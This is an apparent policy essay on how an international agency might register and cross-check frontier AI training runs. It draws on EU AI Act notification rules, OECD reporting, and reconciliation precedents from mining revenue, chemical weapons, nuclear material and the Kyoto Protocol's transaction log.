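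Other proposals would create a registry but no regulator. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions, describes a Global AI Observatory that Geoff Mulgan and others want to model on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would keep a standardised database of incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems, and publish an annual report on the state of AI. The climate panel can work from published research, but much less of the information an AI observatory needs is public. Maas and Villalobos cite researchers who warn that restricted access to data already hampers the study of digital technologies. Without a duty to file, the registry would contain what developers chose to reveal and what outsiders could estimate.

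The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier AI development can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, this removes one objection to any register, whether companies or states supply the entries.

### Notifying the European Commission

Some developers already have to report to a body above the state. The European Union is a supranational body, meaning that its regulations bind companies in its 27 member states without further national law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models. A French developer such as Mistral files with the Commission in Brussels and does not need the French government to forward anything. (In nuclear energy, operators have reported to the Commission under the Euratom treaty for decades.)

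Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This total is cumulative and includes later training stages. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it.

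The second half of that rule makes early notice possible. The cluster in the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP on its sixth day, and if the two weeks began only then, the notice could arrive on day 20. The Act's preamble notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asked developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A developer that estimated a month ahead that it would pass the threshold would have to notify the Commission at least two weeks before the run started. The guidelines accept a 30% error in the estimate, which is enough to cover a developer that assumes its chips will achieve 40% of their peak when they actually achieve 30% or 50%.

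The developer has to send the information showing that its model meets the condition. It may argue that the model does not present systemic risks despite its size, which the Commission can accept or reject. If a developer does not notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to models it has missed. The Commission can also demand documents, including the FLOP used, the training time and the energy consumption, and it can evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The agency in a system of direct filing would need similar powers to deal with companies that underreport.

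Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they put a model on the EU market. Article 54 requires them to first appoint a representative established in the EU. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, and answers the Commission's requests. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and inform the Commission. The Commission can therefore deal with someone in the EU even when the developer's staff and computers are in California.

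The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models or supplying false information. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement are too few to judge whether developers notify on time. The notices are also confidential, so outsiders cannot count late ones. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list will not include filing dates. The amendments that EU institutions negotiated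 in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly concern other parts of the Act, especially the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's proposal left the notification duty unchanged.

There is some evidence that American companies take the law seriously. In May 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate set of internal rules for models covered by the AI Act and a Californian law. Unlike the company's older safety framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds. The legal duty to notify also applies to companies that reject the EU's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, under which they send the Commission additional safety reports. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to notify the Commission of its largest models because that duty comes from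 the Act.

The EU AI Act's notification scheme has a large gap as a record of training runs because it covers only models that developers place on the EU market. A company that trained a model only for its own research in the United States, or sold it only in Asia, would not have to notify the EU. The Act also does not apply to the armed forces. The record therefore covers large models that Europeans can use, and may leave out the ones governments would most want to know about.

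The EU scheme shows that direct filing is administratively practical, and that a developer in one country will file with an institution in another if it has enough to lose. The Commission's leverage comes from legal powers that EU member states have transferred to it and from a market of about 450 million people. An international agency would have neither unless governments gave it similar powers or agreed to bar the models of companies that did not file from their markets.

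### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has no such powers, but developers report to it directly. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

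There are about 40 questions in seven parts. They cover:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages risks and protects its systems against theft and attack;
- what it publishes about its models;
- its internal governance and its handling of incidents;
- whether it labels AI-generated content;
- its research on safety;
- its work for wider social benefit.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, according to an OECD analysis published in September 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Japanese telecommunications companies KDDI, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not report. The high proportion of Japanese companies is probably due in part to their government's role in starting the process.

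The reports describe how a company usually works and give little detail about any particular model. The questionnaire has no questions about a training run's FLOP, dates, number of chips or location. A company can explain at length how it tests its models without revealing that it is about to train a new one. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Readers can compare them with the company's other statements, and publication creates some pressure to answer truthfully, since a false statement could embarrass the company or lead to legal trouble at home.

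The OECD could add questions about individual training runs, and companies would not need their governments' permission to answer. But a run's planned dates and FLOP would help competitors much more than a description of safety procedures, and the OECD publishes the answers online, so it would need a confidential channel before it could expect companies to report these figures. Belfield thinks that sending information to a government or another third party should cause fewer problems with competition law than sending it directly to competitors, so a confidential filing to the OECD might be legally easier than an exchange among developers.

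Even then, companies would have less reason to take part the more they had to hide. Meta and xAI stayed out of the first round without losing market access or being fined. If a participating company left a training run out of its next report, the OECD would have no inspectors to find the run and no rule under which to object.

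## The case for having developers and states both report

If a developer leaves a run out of its filing, the agency may still learn of it from the government of the country where the computers are. That government might report that one customer had used 50,000 chips for three months, and the agency would ask why it had received no filing for the run. A developer's filing can also expose a run that a government left out of its declaration. Neither report has to be complete, as long as the two are unlikely to omit the same run.

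Developers and governments also have different evidence. The developer has its own logs, while the host state can count the chips and obtain rental and electricity records. Krawec recommends that AI verification adopt the IAEA's practice of checking several sources against one another.

### How the agency would match the reports

A procedure for training runs could borrow from existing schemes for mining revenue, chemicals and nuclear material:

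1. Before a run, the agency gives the developer an identifier for it, such as a serial number. The developer passes the number to the data centre's operator, who includes it in its own report to the national authority.
2. The developer and the state submit their reports separately, without seeing each other's figures. The state also lists every large use of chips that has no identifier, because a developer that wanted to hide a run would not request one.
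3. Software pairs the reports by identifier and compares sites, dates, numbers of chips and amounts of computation, much as the Kyoto Protocol's transaction log automatically checked transfers of emission units.
4. The agency disregards differences below a fixed tolerance.
5. If a difference is larger, or a report has no counterpart, the agency asks both sides for an explanation by a deadline. It names the item that differs but withholds the other side's figure, so that neither side can just adopt it.
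6. If the explanations do not settle the matter, inspectors visit the data centre and examine its records.

The tolerance for differences between the two reports determines how large a run can go unnoticed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) queries a difference between two states' figures only if it exceeds the threshold for declaring the chemical. The same rule would make sense for AI, since a gap smaller than the reporting threshold cannot contain a reportable run. A percentage would be riskier, because a 30% tolerance on a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP could hide another run of 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Even under the OPCW's rule, a developer could spread a hidden run over several sites and stay within the tolerance at each, so the agency would also have to add up each developer's gaps across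 sites.

### A worked example

Suppose the host state reports that one customer used 50,000 chips for 100 days. At 40% of peak speed, the usual formula gives about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer reports a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at that site. The agency would query the gap of about 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the reporting threshold were 10^25, but not if it were 10^26.

At full speed, the chips could have performed 4.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer's figure is 28% of that, which is low but possible for a run with many interruptions. Or the chips may have achieved 40% of full speed and the developer used the remaining time for something else, perhaps a second run that it did not report. The two explanations differ most clearly in chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use), and the state's report implies a total of 120 million.

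| | One run at 28% of peak | One run at 40% of peak, plus other work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours used by the reported run | 120 million | 83 million |
| Chip-hours left over | none | 37 million |
| Computation possible in the remainder, at 40% | none | 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The agency should therefore ask the developer how many chip-hours the run took. If the answer is 83 million, the developer has to account for the other 37 million, which may have gone to innocent uses such as small experiments or running finished models for users. If the answer is 120 million, the developer has to show that its chips were that slow.

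The size of the model and its training data would support the developer's total, since training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but they could not rule out a second run. Dated logs and saved copies of the model would help more, because they show how fast training progressed. If the model was finished after 69 days, all the chips were free for the other 31, and electricity records would show whether they were used. The electricity records would also be a check on the state's report, since a customer may rent chips for 100 days and leave some of them unused.

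Inspectors could also repeat a short stretch of the training and measure its speed. A test on a few chips would miss some of the delays that arise when 50,000 chips exchange data, so it would give an upper limit on the full cluster's speed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a general version of this check, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier tests the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The two authors caution that re-running part of a declared workload requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and that identifying a workload from its power consumption is probably difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. In the example, electricity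 records could therefore show that the chips were busy during the last 31 days, but perhaps not whether they were training a model or serving users.

### Why the reports have to be independent

A second report adds little if it repeats the errors of the first. The chance that a run is missing from both is:

P(both omit) = P(developer omits) × P(state omits, if the developer has omitted)

Suppose the developer and the state each omit 20% of runs. If their omissions are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all runs are missing from both reports. If the state copies the developer's filing, or the two agree on what to hide, 20% are missing from both, and the second report reveals no additional runs. If the state reports half of the runs the developer omitted, 10% are missing from both.

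With 60 reportable runs a year, independent reports from developers and states would leave two or three runs undetected, compared with 12 if states copied developers' reports. About 19 runs would appear in only one of the two independent reports, and the agency would have to investigate each of them. Copying produces no such mismatches, so a registry without any may be very accurate or may have only one real source.

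Accidental omissions can be close to independent, because a ministry clerk and a company engineer make different mistakes. Deliberate omissions are often linked, since a government that wants to protect a national developer would leave out the same run as the developer, and comparing their reports would not reveal it. Dual reporting is therefore much better at catching a company that deceives its government than at catching a company and a government that work together. It is more promising where the host state is not the developer's home state and gains nothing from hiding the run.

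### What happened with oil and mining payments

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has the longest experience of comparing reports by companies and governments. It began in the early 2000s to counter secrecy about revenue from oil, gas and mining. Companies report what they paid the government, government agencies report what they received, and an outside firm, the independent administrator, compares the figures and follows up on differences. Participating countries have disclosed $2.6 trillion in revenue this way, according to EITI's *Bridging the gap*.

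After follow-up, the two sets of figures can agree almost perfectly. For 2021, British government agencies reported net receipts of £989.88 million from the companies covered, and the companies reported £989.80 million (UK EITI, 2022). The unexplained £80,000 was less than 0.01% of the total. The government's records also showed £13.48 million from companies outside the comparison, some because their payments were small and others because they had declined to take part. A report based only on company filings would have missed this money.

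A record can be incomplete even when the participants' figures agree closely. Rappler's *Discrepancy in revenue from extraction firms less than 1%* reported that a comparison in the Philippines found a discrepancy of less than 1%, but only 36 of the 52 companies invited had taken part. Semirara, which mined most of the country's coal, had refused. A registry of training runs could likewise show close agreement for ten developers and miss an eleventh that filed nothing, unless states reported that developer's chip use.

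The EITI's board commissioned the consultant Anwar Ravat to review the method, and he examined 30 country reports. *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports* (Ravat, 2019) describes how the administrators spent much of their effort on clerical and timing errors and very seldom uncovered anything substantive. They often compared 20 to 30 kinds of payment for 50 to 100 companies, including sums so small that checking them could cost more than they were worth. Hiring an administrator cost about $100,000 to $125,000 per report. The reports appeared on average 18 months after the end of the financial year, by which time a developer could have trained and released several models.

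Many people also misunderstood what the comparison proved. It could confirm that the government had received what a company said it had paid, but not that the company had paid what it owed. Administrators stated that they had not done an audit. Similarly, two matching reports on an AI training run would not show whether the developer had followed its safety plan.

Ravat also objected that many countries now collect taxes electronically, so the company's payment and the government's receipt are a single entry in one system. Comparing that entry with itself is pointless. The same problem would arise if a developer entered its FLOP count into a government portal and the state declared the number it found there.

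The EITI has since relaxed its requirement for full reconciliation. In May 2020, during the pandemic, its board allowed countries to depart from the requirement if they published more timely and useful information. Germany began a pilot that year that replaced the comparison of payments with an annual risk assessment and plausibility checks, according to D-EITI's *Statement of the MSG*. D-EITI (2024) announced that the international board had confirmed this approach as a standard procedure. Other countries, including Britain, still use full reconciliation. British participants were discussing the implications of risk-based reporting in December 2025, according to minutes published by UK EITI (2025).

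This change weakens the case for comparing every figure indefinitely, but it weakens the case for starting with two reports less. Germany could drop the comparison because it already had reliable tax offices and public auditors. Even there, the administrator found that public audit reports did not cover the relevant payment processing, possibly because the auditors saw no risk in it (D-EITI's *Statement by the MSG on the implementation on the payment reconciliation pilot*). Ravat found that in a few countries with very weak institutions, administrators relied almost entirely on reconciliation to establish that the data were sound. No country has decades of experience in auditing computation, so a new AI agency would be closer to the position of those countries than to Germany's.

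### Shipments of chemicals and nuclear material

Comparisons between countries produce far more mismatches. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, with those that have the fewest peaceful uses in Schedule 1. For Schedules 2 and 3, the exporting and importing states each declare their annual totals. In the declarations for 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, and 567 of them, or 70%, showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. The rate has barely improved since 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers, or 71%, showed discrepancies, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

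The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes, most of which have a counterpart in AI:

- Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes. With training runs, they could confuse 16-bit with 8-bit operations and be wrong by a factor of two.
- A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states declare it in different years. A training run can also continue past the end of a reporting period.
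- One state counts the whole weight of a mixture and the other only the listed chemical in it. A developer might likewise leave out failed attempts that the data centre counts as use.
- A state applies the threshold to each trader separately and ignores the small ones, although their total is above the limit. Several modest rentals by one developer could disappear in the same way.
- Goods pass through a free port whose government does not know about them, or a state names a transit country as the destination. For AI, a company that rents chips and lets them to someone else could hide the real customer.

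The guidance also gives an example of a query. State A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to state B, which declares imports of 20 tonnes. The 35-tonne gap exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW writes to both states. State A checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. This reduces the gap to 15 tonnes, which the OPCW no longer treats as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained it.

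Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both states had notified and declared 28, and only the receiving state had reported the other. The convention requires both states to give advance notice of each Schedule 1 transfer, whereas they declare annual totals for the other schedules. Schedule 1 transfers are also rare, and laboratories that handle such dangerous substances probably keep careful records. Very large training runs are also rare and could be reported individually, so 97% agreement is a more plausible target for them than the 30% achieved with annual totals.

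The IAEA compares reports on a much larger scale. It receives reports of about 500,000 transfers of nuclear material a year and uses software to try to pair each shipment with a receipt. This works for about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). Staff have to handle the rest by hand, and some cases stay open for years. Matching is difficult partly because states with nuclear weapons report many transfers voluntarily, so a shipper may report a transfer that the receiver does not. The software also misses matches when reports use different names for the same batch of material.

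Gilligan and her colleagues recommend that the receiver use the shipper's batch name and declared quantity, and submit corrections afterwards. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) examines linking those names to the numbers on the containers. An AI agency should have the developer and the state use the same name for a training run but report its quantities separately. The shared name lets software match the two reports so that the agency can compare the quantities. If the state copied the developer's FLOP figure and promised to correct it later, the reports would agree at once, and the agency would learn nothing from comparing them until the correction arrived.

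### If most mismatches are clerical

Opponents can argue from this record that staff assigned to dual reporting would mainly find typing errors. The EITI's experience and the causes on the OPCW's list support them. The small number of serious findings is harder to interpret. Companies and governments may have had little to hide, they may have been more honest because someone compared their reports, or they may have hidden the same things. The published discrepancy rates are consistent with all three explanations.

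Clerical errors also make deliberate misreporting easier to hide. If 70% of 60 training runs produced a mismatch, the agency would have 42 cases, and a developer that had concealed something could claim that it had also mixed up its units. At the error rate for Schedule 1 transfers, there would be about two cases, and inspectors could look into both. The agency therefore has to prevent most clerical errors through fixed units, common reporting dates and an identifier for every run. This would be easier than with nuclear material, because the agency would handle dozens of runs rather than half a million shipments.

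The international body would also need to be able to act on the mismatches that remain. On the OPCW's reply form, a state can answer that it has checked its data and found no error, which leaves the discrepancy unresolved. In 2024, with 567 discrepancies on file, no state requested a challenge inspection. Most of those discrepancies surely did not justify one, but a developer with an unexplained gap of 37 million chip-hours should not be able to resolve it just by confirming its own figure.

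Comparing the two sets of figures would cost little. An EITI administrator may compare up to 3,000 pairs of figures for one report, while 60 training runs with eight figures each would yield 480 pairs. Gathering the state's own evidence would cost more, since officials would have to inspect data centres, obtain electricity records and trace customers who rent through intermediaries. Governments would be tempted to save this money by copying the developer's filing. The agency could guard against that by requiring each state to submit the operator's records along with its figures, and by checking a few of those records on site every year.

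## The Kyoto Protocol's national registries and central transaction log

With dual reporting, an agency looks for errors after both reports have arrived. The Kyoto Protocol used a different mixed system, which could stop an error before anyone's records changed. Under this 1997 treaty, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions and could trade the emission rights they did not need. Each country kept a registry of these rights, in which companies could hold accounts. The international transaction log, a central computer system run by the UN climate secretariat, checked the transfers between countries. It operated from November 2007 to March 2026.

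### Accounts and serial numbers

Each tradable unit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The accounting rules that the parties adopted in 2005, published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), required every country with an emission limit to keep its registry as a standardised database. The registry had at least one account for the government and one for each company the government had authorised to hold units. Every unit had a unique serial number that included its country of origin, its type and the period for which it was valid, and it could be in only one account in one registry at a time.

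A company gave its instructions to the national registry, and only the registry exchanged messages with the log. In this respect the system resembled state declarations. The exception was the Clean Development Mechanism, which issued credits for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. The secretariat ran its registry, and according to UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol*, only project participants held accounts there. Many were companies, so an international body kept accounts for private firms, although a firm needed a government's authorisation to take part and could not trade with other account holders inside the registry.

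### How a transfer worked

Suppose a German company sold 10,000 units to a Japanese one. Howard, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Data Exchange Standards for Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. The German registry sends the log a proposal that lists the type of transaction, the units and the two accounts.
2. The log confirms that the message is authentic and tests the proposal against the Kyoto rules, for example whether Germany would still hold the minimum reserve of units that each country must keep. If the proposal passes, the log marks the units as unavailable for any other transaction. Because Germany is in the EU, a second log run by the European Commission then applies the EU's own rules.
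3. The Japanese registry receives the proposal and accepts or rejects it.
4. If it accepts, the log changes its own record, and from that moment the transfer counts as complete. If any check has failed, the log terminates the transaction and returns an error code.
5. The log instructs both registries to update their records, and they confirm that they have done so.

Units are locked while a transfer is pending, so the seller cannot sell them twice. If the transaction stalls for 24 hours, the log cancels it and releases the units, so a broken connection does not lock them up indefinitely.

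Many of the checks are simple. Under UNFCCC's *ITL Technical Specification* (2004), a transaction number must start with the letters of a registry code and continue with digits only. Otherwise the sender receives error code 2001. Such checks would remove many of the clerical errors in chemical declarations, because the sender has to correct the mistake before the entry is recorded.

Each registry and the log also periodically compared their records of the registry's holdings, on a schedule their administrators agreed. Both took a snapshot at the same moment, and the registry sent its totals for each type of unit and account. If the totals matched, the comparison usually ended there. If they did not, the log requested the individual blocks of units, and then the transaction history of any block that differed. The administrators found and corrected the cause by hand, and a new comparison followed.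 The log needed detailed records only when something was wrong. The same procedure would suit an AI agency that wants to hold as few trade secrets as possible.

### Volumes, errors and costs

The log handled 5,105 transactions between October 2024 and September 2025, which took an average of 1.1 seconds to complete, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025). It terminated none for breaking the rules and cancelled none for delay, and no comparison of holdings found an inconsistency. But the year was an easy test, because transfers between national registries had ended in September 2023 and 5,031 of the transactions were cancellations of units, in which a holder permanently withdraws them from use.

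The accounts of the Clean Development Mechanism are better evidence because they cover its whole history. By 19 November 2025, it had issued 2,457 million credits. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026) shows where they were:

| Location or use | Credits (millions) |
|---|---|
| Cancelled or retired in national registries | 1,428 |
| Pending in the mechanism's own registry | 423 |
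| In national holding accounts | 376 |
| Voluntarily cancelled in the mechanism's registry | 192 |
| In the mechanism's holding account | 38 |
| **Total** | **2,457** |

After 18 years and transfers across dozens of countries, the rounded figures still add up to the number issued.

The countries paid for the log through fees of about $11.2 million for 2007 to 2009 and €28.5 million from 2010 onwards. National registries were a separate expense. From January 2024 to August 2025, the secretariat spent €2.2 million on the log, or about €1.3 million a year. That is roughly €260 per transaction at the 2024–25 volume. Most contractor spending went on hosting, security and support rather than new software, so a register of 60 training runs a year would have many of the same fixed costs.

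The system took years to set up. The first final version of the technical standards dates from December 2004, but most EU registries did not connect to the log until October 2008, nine months after the first period of emission limits began. Later, the parties could not agree on how some countries should carry unused units into the second period, so the UNFCCC never issued a final version of the standards for that period. Software can apply a rule automatically only if governments have agreed on it, so a dispute over whether failed attempts count towards a run's FLOP could also prevent an AI register's standards from being finalised.

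The log could block invalid transfers but could not force a government to retire units on time. In September 2025, two years after the deadline, Liechtenstein retired the 1.6 million units it needed to meet its second-period target.

### The thefts of 2010 and 2011

The worst failures occurred in the EU's emissions trading system, whose allowances at the time were also Kyoto units. In January 2010, criminals sent companies emails that appeared to come from the registry authorities and led to a fake website. Several German firms entered their passwords, and the thieves moved about 250,000 allowances, worth some €3 million, out of their accounts. In November 2010, thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian subsidiary of the cement company Holcim. In January 2011, thieves stole allowances in Austria, the Czech Republic and other countries. The Commission suspended transfers throughout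 the EU on 19 January and let each national registry reopen only after it showed that it met minimum security standards. Some remained closed into April.

The main weakness was the security of the national registries. Many let users log in with just a name and a password, and some poorly checked the identity of people opening accounts. The central log worked as its designers had intended. It verified that a message came from the Romanian registry and that the units and accounts existed, but it could not check whether the person using the account worked for Holcim.

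The central design made the damage worse. Transfers were final within seconds, so stolen allowances could pass through several countries before the owner noticed, and neither log delayed unusually large transfers so that owners could object. Stolen allowances were also hard to recover. Holcim sued the Commission, which ran the EU log, for refusing to reveal where its stolen allowances were or to block them, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2014. A central operator may therefore be able to trace a false entry but have no duty to correct it, unless the treaty imposes one.

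The EU decided in 2009, before the thefts, to replace the national systems with a single Union Registry, but the thefts strongly influenced its security rules. The Union Registry took over the national accounts in June 2012. The Commission runs the software, while national administrators still check account holders' identities. New safeguards included a second way to confirm a user's identity, approval of transfers by another person, and a delay before many transfers took effect. The EU regulation that contains *Technical requirements of the registries system* (2010) also required each new version of a registry to pass tests before connecting to either log. The Kyoto rules allowed countries to share a system as long as each national registry remained distinct, so EU members could centralise the technology while legally keeping their own registries. However, a successful attack on the shared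 software could affect every member at once.

Other abuses used only valid transfers. Traders bought allowances free of value added tax in one EU country, charged the tax when they sold them in another, and disappeared without paying it to the government. Europol estimated the losses at about €5 billion. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute concluded in 2015 that about three quarters of the credits from Joint Implementation, Kyoto's scheme for projects in industrialised countries, probably did not represent additional cuts in emissions. The log could verify the credits' serial numbers and the accounts they moved between, but not whether the projects behind them had reduced emissions.

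### The registries under the Paris Agreement

The parties decided in November 2025 to shut the log down. The countries with emission limits had met them, transactions were declining, and national registries were expensive to maintain. The log stopped on 31 March 2026, and the British registry closed the next day, according to *Access your UK Kyoto Protocol Registry account*. The UNFCCC had warned that without adapted software, a registry probably could not process even cancellations, because it would still be waiting for the log's approval. The Clean Development Mechanism's registry continues to cancel credits until the end of 2026, and the secretariat must preserve its data for at least 15 years.

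Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, allows countries to trade emission reductions again, under a looser system. A participating country can build its own registry, use another one it has access to, or use an international registry that the secretariat provides. No central log has to approve each transfer before it takes effect. Countries report their transfers, the secretariat checks the reports for consistency in a common database, and experts review them. A separate registry serves the UN-supervised credit mechanism under Article 6.4, the successor to the Clean Development Mechanism.

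The international part has developed slowly. Szabo (2024) reported in *UN cancels tender to build centralised Article 6 registry system* that the UN had dropped its search for a contractor but expected an interim solution by the end of that year. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 experts weigh plan to repurpose voluntary credit cancellation platform* (2026) reported that in May 2026 officials were still considering whether to adapt an existing credit cancellation platform for the Article 6.4 mechanism. Holders of old Kyoto credits have until 31 December 2026 to request their transfer to the Article 6.4 registry.

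For AI, letting each country choose between running its own registry and using a hosted one may be more useful than the Kyoto technology. The United States and China would almost certainly insist on their own registries, while a country with one large data centre and no AI regulator could use one hosted by the agency. Its own government would still be responsible for the entries, and all registries would have to use the same format.

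### What would work for training runs

Emission units exist only as entries in the system, so the log could stop a transfer by rejecting it. A training run takes place in a data centre whether or not anyone registers it, so a register of training runs could perform only some of the log's functions.

| Function | For emission units | For training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifiers | A serial number for each unit | A number for each run, with codes for the developer and the states involved |
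| Common format | The same codes in every registry | Fixed units, dates and number formats |
| Automatic checks | The log rejects entries that break the rules | Software can find missing or impossible figures |
| Blocking | Units cannot move without approval | Training can begin without an entry |
| Completeness | All units must add up to the number issued | There is no known total of runs |

Automatic checks could cover more than the format. A unit can be in only one account at a time, and a chip can likewise do only a limited amount of work. Suppose the agency knows that a data centre has 50,000 chips. If one developer reports using 40,000 of them from March to May and another reports using 20,000 in April, software would immediately flag that both reports cannot be right. However, if the second developer hid its run by filing nothing, the register would show 10,000 apparently unused chips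 and no contradiction. The check detects only reports of more computation than a site could perform, so it would miss developers who hide runs by reporting less.

The agency should also accept faulty filings, mark the errors and ask for corrections. When the Kyoto log rejected a proposed transaction, the transaction did not take place and the registry could try again. But if an AI agency rejected a filing because the FLOP figure was in the wrong format, the run would continue and the agency would have no record of it.

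In the Kyoto system, the closest equivalent of a training run is the emissions. A power station emits carbon dioxide regardless of what is in its owner's account. The parties therefore needed a second record, in which each country estimated its emissions and international experts reviewed the estimate. At the end of each period, each country had to have retired enough units to cover those emissions. The log did not measure emissions, so its low error rate is not evidence that states would report training runs accurately.

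A treaty could limit computation and issue each state allowances, measured in FLOP, for a log to control. The log could prevent two developers from using the same allowance, but not stop a developer from training a model without one. That would require controlling access to the chips. For example, data centre operators could be forbidden to start a large job until the customer supplied a valid number from the register. This might work for rented computers, but a developer that owns its data centres would be checking itself, so the agency would need inspectors on site or chips that do not run large jobs without an authorisation code.

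## Whether a treaty can bind an AI company directly

Software can reject a faulty filing, but it cannot oblige a developer to send one. That takes a legal duty, or a bargain in which the developer files in return for something it wants. Whether a treaty could create the duty by itself depends on three things that are easily confused:

- whether international law can place duties on companies at all;
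- whether a national court would enforce such a duty without a national statute;
- who would punish a company that ignored it.

States can create duties for companies by treaty. But American courts would almost certainly not enforce a duty to file unless Congress had passed a law to implement it, and punishment nearly always depends on states.

### Duties for companies in international law

Treaties normally bind only the states that join them. In a 1928 case about railway workers in Danzig, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a treaty can also create rights and obligations for individuals if the parties intend it to. Some treaties impose obligations on companies. Article 137 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids states and companies to appropriate any part of the deep seabed, and an oil pollution convention makes tanker owners liable for spills from their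 ships.

Scholars disagree, mainly over human rights, about whether companies also have duties that no treaty expressly gives them. Markos Karavias's *Corporate Obligations under International Law* (2013) concludes that they generally do not. Ryngaert (2016), in a review of the book, agrees that states have been very reluctant to bind companies directly. The main exceptions are contracts with international institutions, such as seabed exploration agreements and World Bank loans.

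The best argument for Karavias's position is that states make international law and decide who else it binds. If judges could transfer duties from states to companies without the states' consent, companies could not know what their duties were. Karavias adds that a court would have to weigh the rights of the person harmed against the company's own rights, including property rights, whereas a state has no human rights to weigh.

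On the other side, David Bilchitz, quoted in Bernaz and Pietropaoli (2020), finds it unfair that whoever is mainly responsible for a harm cannot be held to account internationally, and he wants a treaty that expressly binds companies. Bernaz and Pietropaoli argue that the law of the sea shows how one treaty can give duties to both states and companies. Some judges are also open to the idea that international law can bind companies directly. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers sued a Canadian mining company over alleged forced labour. Canada's Supreme Court let the case proceed because it was not obvious that companies are exempt from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The parties settled before any court decided the question.

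Bilchitz gives a better reason to create direct duties than to believe they already exist. The dispute matters less for training runs, because existing law contains no duty to report them and a treaty would have to create one anyway. A duty to file is also easier to impose on a company than a duty to respect human rights, since the treaty can state exactly who must send what and when. Ryngaert's objection still applies, though. He doubts that direct duties would change much, because international obligations often come without international enforcement.

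### Contracts for the deep seabed

The nearest global precedent for direct filing is seabed mining. The law of the sea convention, which has about 170 parties, puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of seabed minerals beyond national waters. A company that wants to explore for them signs a contract with the Authority, normally for 15 years, and receives exclusive rights to an area. Within 90 days of the end of each year, it must send the Authority a report on its exploration, environmental monitoring and spending.

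The company also needs a sponsoring state. The convention requires the sponsor to ensure, through its own legal system, that the company complies with its contract and the convention. Bernaz and Pietropaoli note that the sponsor is not liable for damage the company causes if the sponsor has adopted laws and administrative measures reasonably appropriate for securing compliance.

In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, explained these duties in an advisory opinion. The small island state of Nauru had prompted the request because it worried that sponsoring a company could expose it to costs it could not afford. The Chamber's main answers were:

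- The sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, but does not guarantee the result.
- A contract between the sponsor and the company is not enough. The sponsor needs laws and must enforce them.
- The sponsor also has duties of its own, for example to take precautions against environmental damage.
- Rich and poor sponsors have the same general responsibilities, since companies might otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest.
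- If the sponsor has done its part and the company cannot pay for the damage, the sponsor does not have to cover the rest.

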